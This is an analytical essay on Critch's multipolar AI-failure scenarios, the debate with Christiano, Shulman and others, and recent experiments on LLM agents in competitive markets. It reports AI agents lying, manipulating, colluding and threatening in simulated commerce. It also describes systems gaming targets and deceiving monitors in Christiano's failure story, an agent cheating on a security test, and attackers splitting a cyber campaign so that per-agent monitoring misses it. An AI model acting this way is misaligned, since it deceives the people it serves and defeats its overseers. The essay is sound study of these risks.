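| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The percentages are the chances of disaster. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more information. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can see how close its nearest rival is, and a narrow lead is very dangerous. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1, it has to keep its safety level at or below 0.3, or the rival would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake.

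Adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. Secrecy about capabilities often lowers the risk in their model, but they noted it could also make trust harder to build. The model leaves out negotiation during the race and assumes one team wins outright, so its percentages are not forecasts.

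No team in the model wants a disaster, and each chooses its best response to the others. But as in the races ARCHES described, the disaster could still be a failure of one-to-one alignment, and alignment techniques that slowed teams down less would help. Halving the slowdown from precautions would have the same effect as doubling µ, and would cut the 60% risk in the table to 20%.

### Does competition favour worse behaviour?

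The Production Web also depends on competition favouring AI systems that serve people less well. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this by training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. (Moloch is the blogger Scott Alexander's name for whatever perpetuates a system that everyone hates.)

The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. They were instructed to be truthful. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained the models on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for falsehoods and other harms. The table shows the results of the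 second method.

| Task | Model | Comparisons won against the original model | Messages flagged as false or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% before, 1.3% after |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% before, 2.6% after |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% before, 7.2% after |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% before, 6.4% after |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% before, 4.8% after |
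| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% before, 5.5% after |

Both models also used more populist rhetoric and encouraged harmful behaviour more. The gains in persuasion held with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons.

The paper's best-known figures, a 7.5% rise in engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation, sound more dramatic than these. The engagement figure is how far Qwen's win rate exceeded 50%, and the disinformation figure is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. For sales and elections, the abstract pairs gains from one training run with harms from another. In sales, for example, the 6.3% gain and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods.

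With the simpler method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but its win rate barely changed. Some of the harm may therefore be a side effect of training rather than something the audience rewarded. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell under both methods.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, but later experiments have tested the premise in other ways. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with one whose instructions were an altered copy of a successful agent's. The agents had no memory and never learned how the market worked.

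Every agent earned 100 units per answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even. The other didn't penalise mistakes but charged 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) an agent wrote. In a third population, which had no market, the researchers replaced agents at random.

| Condition | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 |
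|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Charges for writing | 37% | 10% |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% |

In Pilgrim and colleagues' study, the market favoured instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" when writing was expensive, and agents that didn't work through the problem usually got it wrong. No agent was trying to cheat its customers, and the trend continued as agents came and went, which makes this close to a small-scale RAAP. But the same process produced excellent agents when mistakes were expensive. Competition rewarded what the market paid for, including any side effects. The study used only one model and one task, and few real customers would keep paying for wrong answers that they could easily check.

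Customers may find it harder to check a company's promises. In Ying, Dai and colleagues' *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competed for contracts by describing their abilities to a client, then revised their own instructions after seeing the results. The researchers concluded that agents evolve towards deception. However, the agents revised their instructions only once, and 80% to 94% of sessions contained a lie before that revision. Agents given permission to lie did so more often, but did not reliably win more contracts.

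Behaviour also did not steadily worsen in the vending-machine competitions that Andon Labs ran. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, classified 2,583 emails between agents from 20 simulated years. They found lies, manipulation, threats or collusion in 12.6% of the emails, and in every run. An agent was more likely to send such an email if it had recently received one from the same agent, but these emails became less common over the course of the year. The rate depended heavily on the model, ranging from 3.5% to 38.1%, though more capable models were not consistently worse.

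Changing the market can also change how agents behave. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) compares markets that rely on reputation with markets that also have a warrant mechanism, which gives honest sellers a cost advantage. With the mechanism, deception fell almost to zero when sellers faced higher fees or a debt crisis. It worked less well in a price war, which squeezed profit margins and reduced the advantage of honesty. Tewolde and colleagues similarly found that competition rewarded cooperation when agents could sign contracts. Critch's premise is therefore most plausible where buyers can't judge quality or the harm falls on someone else.

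### Are real companies that efficient?

One reader praised Critch's post as among the most important on AI risk but doubted its economics. In the stories, a large part of the economy always adopts the most efficient technology, but real companies, especially large ones, can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. The reader thought more detailed stories could deal with most of these problems.

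The objection bears more on how fast the Production Web would grow than on whether it would grow. If automated companies start with 1% of an economy's output, and their output grows 20% faster each year than everyone else's, they will produce half of the total after about 25 years. If their output grows only 5% faster, this will take about 94 years. Inefficient companies would therefore give governments more time to respond, and a good response could remove the automated companies' advantage altogether.

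### Is the main danger still what agents want?

Another reader agreed that structural problems were real but called the post a distraction from the biggest problems, which they said concern agents and their goals. The Production Web partly supports this view. Critch wrote that the companies' true objectives were opaque and came from training the early software for productive business practices. If their AI systems had cared strongly about human survival, it is hard to see why they would have used up the oxygen.

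An agent-agnostic process can still depend on what the group as a whole wants. The group walking to the restaurant would keep going under a new leader, but would stop if everyone lost their appetite. Similarly, one well-aligned company might lose its customers to the others, but if almost every company had well-aligned AI, the disaster might never happen. Critch, Christiano and Carl Shulman went on to argue about how much danger would remain in that case.

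## Would solving one-to-one alignment remove most of the risk?

Several people who worked on AI risk argued with Critch in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, because they thought the disasters it describes were mostly ordinary alignment failures. His main critics were Christiano, Carl Shulman (who co-wrote the paper on races between cautious teams) and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment. Rohin Shah, who then wrote a newsletter about alignment research, took a position between Critch and his critics.

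None of them denied that well-aligned systems can fail together. Christiano agreed that an aligned system won't automatically be good at bargaining. Shulman thought it possible but unlikely that the United States and China would wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even if both had aligned AI advisers. They disagreed about how large such failures are and what a new researcher should work on.

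| | If one-to-one alignment worked well, how much danger would remain? | What should an extra researcher work on? |
|---|---|---|
| Critch | A lot | Cooperation among many people and many AI systems |
| Christiano | Little from competition alone | Alignment is among the best options, and better human institutions would help too |
| Shulman | A minority of the original risk | Alignment, and coordination between the people developing AI |
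| Shah | Little, but good coordination would help about as much | Whichever interests them more, with a slight preference for alignment |

### Would the companies ruin their own shareholders?

Christiano asked why a company whose AI systems served its shareholders would end up killing those shareholders. He argued that an aligned company in the Production Web would automate as fully as its rivals, trade with the same partners and reinvest nearly everything. Competition would force it to produce efficiently, but the company could still choose how to use the proceeds. If oxygen or farmland ran short, its systems would work as hard to secure them as they did to secure electricity. An aligned chief executive would also warn the board and look for a way out, since the outcome would be terrible for everyone.

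Critch replied with a more detailed account of how a company might drift. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board's corrections keep its decisions close to what the board wants. Then rivals drop these meetings and move faster, so the board tells its own chief executive to drop them too, even after the chief executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards don't reach a deal, and antitrust law may make one harder to reach. The chief executive obeys its board throughout, while the company serves people less and less.

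Christiano considered this a central example of misalignment. If a system keeps its owner happy with each decision but drifts further from what she really wants, it is doing what alignment research tries to prevent.

Part of the dispute was about what "aligned" means. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree, because he expected researchers to improve it without ever perfecting it. Christiano accepted this framing but thought the story required a very low degree of alignment. Another commenter suggested that the answer depends on how much work it takes to correct the system in the meetings. On this view, if a small team could do it in a couple of days, the system was nearly aligned and the boards' real problem was competition, but if it took a large share of the effort that went into training the system, the system was badly aligned from the start.

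Under Christiano's own 2018 definition, the chief executive could count as aligned even while making mistakes, like the assistant who bought apples. If it is trying to serve the board but the board members have stopped telling it what they want, it lacks information rather than good motives. But a lack of information explains only subtle errors, such as misjudging how shareholders feel about a merger. It wouldn't explain depriving them of breathable air, because an AI system would know without being told that they want to breathe.

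A different commenter questioned whether companies serve their shareholders even now, since they mostly try to raise the share price, which can conflict with shareholders' other interests. Suppose a factory's pollution earns a company an extra $1 million and costs each of 1,000 residents $5,000. A resident who owns 0.1% of the company gains $1,000 from the pollution and loses $5,000. An AI system that faithfully maximised the share price would pollute, and this owner would be worse off. This conflict is a more plausible starting point for Critch's story than a company that values production for its own sake. How much risk "solving alignment" would remove therefore depends heavily on whether it includes giving AI systems the right instructions.

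### How quickly would competition erode human values?

Christiano next considered the cost of keeping people safe and comfortable. Those who pay it spend some income that a ruthless competitor would reinvest, so they will own a shrinking share of the world, though he thought it would shrink very slowly. If the average owner saves 99% of her income and you save 95%, he wrote, your share will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

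The real loss is smaller under the simplest model of growth. Suppose everyone earns the same rate of return, r, and reinvests a fraction s of what they earn. Wealth then grows at the rate s × r. While the economy grows by a factor of G, your wealth grows by a factor of G^(0.95/0.99), so your share is multiplied by:

G^(0.95/0.99 − 1) = 10,000^(−0.0404) ≈ 0.69

You lose 31% of your share, closer to a third than a half, and you are still about 6,900 times richer than when you started. You would lose half only after the economy had grown about 28-million-fold. Christiano's slip therefore made his argument look weaker than it is.

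The assumption of equal returns matters more. Critch's boards were worried about speed, not about how much they spent on people. If caution makes a company's wealth grow more slowly, the loss can be much larger:

| Your growth rate, as a share of the average | What remains of your share after the economy grows 10,000-fold |
|---|---|
| 96% (Christiano's example) | 69% |
| 90% | 40% |
| 75% | 10% |
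| 50% | 1% |

The argument shows that competition won't make it too expensive to feed people, but it doesn't show that human oversight would be only a small competitive disadvantage. Christiano answered that a well-aligned system doesn't need to be slowed down, because it can act at full speed and still let its owners decide how to use what it earns. He acknowledged that his argument would fail if one-to-one alignment turned out to be hard.

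Growth could also be less even than in this model. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers an economy in which bigger countries grow faster, so an early lead keeps widening. But countries that trade a lot grow more like a single economy, and a slower country can share in its partners' growth. By the same reasoning, cautious companies would lose less if they could keep trading with reckless ones, though in Critch's story the automated companies eventually stop needing anyone else.

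Christiano added that taxes already move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than his example required. Countries with low taxes might gain on the others, but he expected this to be even slower, and wars typically take wealth much faster. He thought competition was most likely to do harm through war between blocs with different savings rates, or through a race into space while property rights were insecure. Both are failures of bargaining, so he accepted that a serious danger could remain between aligned systems, though not the one Critch described.

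### Would ruthless companies cooperate better?

Critch's reply focused on bargaining instead of spending. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture develops that cares only about efficiency and power. It changes A too gradually for the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. Its automated companies make A more productive, and A begins to threaten B. By then, A's leaders can't suppress the subculture, and B allows a similar one to grow to keep up. The two subcultures cooperate better than A and B do, and eventually take over from both.

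Christiano asked why the subculture would win, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest to gain influence. Critch cited a suggestion by Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, that groups with unified values might outcompete groups with mixed values because they coordinate more easily.

Christiano tested this with an example. Suppose American and Chinese companies both make widgets. If an American company gives its best ideas to its Chinese rivals, it earns less and competition eliminates it. If it sells the ideas at a good price, it does well, but the United States would also want it to do that. He saw no reason for the widget makers to cooperate with each other more than their countries did. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But companies that cared about people could make the same deal.

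Christiano had the stronger argument in this part of the exchange. Dai's suggestion is about groups that want the same thing, but the same instruction, "Maximise my own profit", gives the two companies rival goals. Critch would need to explain why companies that want only power find it easier to trust one another. He suggested that simple aims, such as producing more, are easier to negotiate over than aims that people can hardly put into words. That may be true, but he gave no concrete example.

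They also returned to their earlier dispute about when companies release AI systems. Critch now expected companies to release systems once they were reliable enough to give their owners an advantage over competitors, but that level of reliability might fall well short of what a world full of such systems would need to be safe. Christiano pointed out that in the Production Web, the owners eventually get nothing, so the systems weren't reliable even for them. They agreed to leave the question open, partly because, as Critch noted, companies keep much of the relevant information confidential.

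### Would aligned advisers warn governments in time?

Shulman argued that even if companies couldn't stop themselves, governments could stop them. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. Together they had an even larger share of AI and computing. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction, and they have avoided nuclear war with one another.

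If leaders had AI advisers aligned well enough not to lie about a coming disaster, they would learn that they and everyone else were about to die. A handful of governments could then agree to slow down without falling behind smaller competitors. Shulman concluded that reasonably effective one-to-one alignment would remove "a supermajority of the risk".

He allowed for one exception, in which AI lets tiny companies or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers can stop them. The later post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* started from a gloomier view but reached a similar conclusion. Its author expected people to solve alignment, at least in the sense of making AI systems follow individuals' intentions, and feared what they would then do with those systems. After discussing the post with readers, the author thought humanity could survive if there were only a handful of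 superintelligent systems, controlled by a few governments.

Aligned systems also help people with bad aims. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Claude for cyber espionage. According to Anderson, the group had Claude break the campaign into tasks that looked harmless, then gave those tasks to other Claude agents. Those agents were doing what their principal wanted. Shulman's argument covers such cases only if governments can find and stop the people responsible.

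Critch put the chance of a fatal "race to the bottom" at 10% or more this century. In this scenario, two or more cultures gradually give up control over their technology until humanity dies out against its will. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at no more than about 3%. These estimates contradict Shulman's claim less directly than they seem to, because they concern how many parties are involved, not whether their AI systems are aligned. Shulman thought it quite possible that a robot rebellion would include software from more than one company or country, and he believed better alignment would prevent most such rebellions too.

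A commenter challenged this more directly by describing a version of Flash War in which the systems are mostly aligned. Each government hands military decisions to an AI system that it wrongly believes is excellent at making them. The systems advise their governments, in good faith, to threaten immediate retaliation. The conflicting threats lead to war, and events move too fast for people to take back control.

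Shulman mainly doubted that governments would irreversibly hand so much power to such incompetent systems. He argued that an AI system in charge of nuclear weapons should be able to forecast the risk and warn its government. The commenter answered that leaders might trust a system in war because it had done well at everything else, and that governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. The commenter added that if leaders could tell that their system was bad at bargaining, this might be because cooperation researchers had already built the tests.

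Shulman's argument depends on more than alignment as Christiano defines it. Under that definition, an overconfident adviser with good motives is aligned. But to prevent the war, governments also need advisers that know the limits of their own judgement.

### Could aligned AI systems solve the rest?

Kosoy and Shulman both thought that people might not have to solve the multi-agent problems themselves, because once people had aligned and highly capable AI systems, they could ask those systems to do the research. Kosoy added that an uncooperative system would have reason to make itself cooperative if it saw even a small chance that others would do the same. She thought one-to-one alignment was plausibly the only problem people need to solve, but she wanted more research on the question.

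Some evidence supports them. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, selfish agents did well with contracts they had designed themselves, but the researchers supplied the means of enforcement. So AI systems may be able to design a good agreement long before anyone is ready to enforce it.

Aligned systems might also solve the problem too late. Suppose that AI systems become good enough to run companies and armies two years before they become good enough to solve the theory of bargaining. Their owners will use them in those two years, and some actions, such as making a binding threat, may be impossible to undo. Aligned systems can solve the problem for everyone only if people consult them first and wait for the answer, and Critch's boards could not agree to wait.

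Some people go further and expect advanced AI systems to coordinate so well that they effectively act as one agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, argued in 2022 that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, because they can reason about one another's code. In the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), American and Chinese AI systems design a shared successor, Consensus-1, to enforce a treaty between them.

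If this view is right, one-to-one alignment matters even more. Aligned systems would make the deals their principals needed, while misaligned ones would unite against people, and nobody could rely on one system to keep another in check. Bargaining theory gives some reason to doubt the view, because principals would still have reason to exaggerate what they want, even when instructing their own agents. Agents that merge would also have to decide how much weight to give each principal's wishes, which is the dispute the merger was supposed to end. The view also concerns systems far more capable than those that failed to coordinate in Cat & Dog, so we can infer little from it about the years before such systems arrive.

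### Does the disaster need both failures?

In April 2021, Christiano published his own account of a catastrophe, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. "Outer" alignment concerns whether the objective used in training matches what people want. In the story, companies and governments train AI systems to produce results that look good to people. When a system is found to have gamed its targets, people correct it and add more monitoring, much of it done by other AI systems. This works for a time, but fewer and fewer people can tell whether the results are really good. Eventually the machines control the sensors, and everything appears to be going well while people lose control of the world. Christiano had described a similar slow disaster in *What failure looks like*, in which machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure.

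Both stories involve competition, automation that nobody understands, and failed attempts to regulate it. Shah thought that Critch presented his mainly as a failure of coordination and Christiano presented his as a failure of alignment, but that each story needed both failures to be plausible. AI systems that did what people wanted would not deceive the monitors, and people who could coordinate would stop using systems they didn't understand. Critch agreed with Shah.

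Solving alignment and solving coordination could therefore each remove most of the risk. Suppose a disaster requires both that alignment remains poor and that coordination fails, and that these have independent chances of 50% and 20%. The risk is then 10%, and solving either problem removes all of it. Cutting the chance of poor alignment by five points lowers the risk to 9%, while cutting the chance of failed coordination by five points lowers it to 7.5%. So even someone who accepts that solving alignment would be enough could have reason to work on coordination. The real chances are unknown, and they are unlikely to be independent, because companies in a hurry tend to release worse-aligned systems.

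One commenter thought the practical disagreement was over how to handle systems that are only moderately aligned. Critch's approach implies that good institutions, close monitoring and less competition could keep them in check. In Christiano's story, people try this and it eventually fails. If people can't keep this up indefinitely, it only buys time to fix the systems themselves, though that time could still be valuable.

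### Who else will do the work?

Critch's advice to new researchers depended largely on what work others would do without their help. Companies have a commercial reason to make their AI systems obey them, but less reason to pay for research that would make everyone's systems safe together. He told Christiano that he would change his mind if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what they want. His advice was mainly for people who would otherwise work on making AI more capable, and he did not want existing alignment researchers to switch.

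Christiano replied that the companies in Critch's story try to control their systems and fail. Events since then support him on this point. OpenAI did not want its agents to cheat on a security test or attack Hugging Face, and Anthropic did not want its business training to make Opus 4.7 dishonest. Both companies had strong commercial incentives to prevent these failures, but the failures happened anyway, so alignment researchers still have useful work to do.

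Christiano also doubted that the research Critch recommended was the best way to improve coordination. He expected reasonably aligned AI systems to face much the same coordination problems as people do, so he thought it was generally more useful to help existing people and institutions than to study multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice. Critch thought technical research could help people too, and gave the example of blockchain technology, which lets strangers make agreements that software carries out automatically.

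Shah came to think that the choice between the two fields mattered less than he had first thought, and that for any one person it mattered less than which subject they found more interesting. Critch welcomed this and wondered whether he should encourage people to work on both.

### Did multi-agent research stay neglected?

During the exchange, Critch predicted that researchers concerned with existential risk would neglect multi/multi delegation for at least another three to five years. Critch published the post on 31 March 2021, so that period ended between early 2024 and early 2026. Nobody seems to have counted the researchers in each field, but the prediction looks roughly right for the first three years and less accurate by the fifth.

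Funding came early, with a $15 million commitment to the Cooperative AI Foundation in May 2021, but the foundation did not publish its taxonomy of multi-agent risks until 2025. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that it concentrated on individual models for a long time. *Distributional AGI Safety*, published by researchers at the company in December 2025, argues that general intelligence might first appear in a network of more limited agents with complementary skills. It proposes placing such agents in controlled markets, with audits, reputations and human oversight. Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents and the foundation's $10 million funding call with Google DeepMind and others followed in 2026.

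Tests of AI agents also cover interactions between agents more than Critch might have expected. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung et al., 2026) examined 40 benchmarks from April 2023 to March 2026. In nine of them, the main source of danger was the interaction between agents. Only six focused on dangers from within a single agent, such as scheming or resistance to shutdown, which are among the central worries of one-to-one alignment.

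But Li and colleagues warned that benchmark counts often overstate how deeply a risk has been studied, and only 5 of the 40 benchmarks used realistic software environments or live systems. They also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and found no sign that the four ranked the models' safety similarly. None of the four was a multi-agent benchmark, so a model's rank on them may not reflect how safely it behaves in a group.

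Companies' own safety checks lag further behind. System cards still contain almost no multi-agent tests, and Anderson believes all current monitoring follows each agent separately, which can miss a harmful task that someone has divided among many agents. Companies already train agents to take direction from other agents, and Anderson expects this training to become more common and more complex because companies want groups of agents to take on larger tasks.

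Governments have also begun to pay attention. The second *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 30 countries backed in 2026, expanded its coverage of AI agents and warned that interactions between them add new risks. Reid and colleagues went into more detail in their August 2026 report for the Australian government. For each risk, they looked for who was in a position to act, and for some they found no existing organisation that was. The report describes these gaps for policymakers but makes no policy recommendations.
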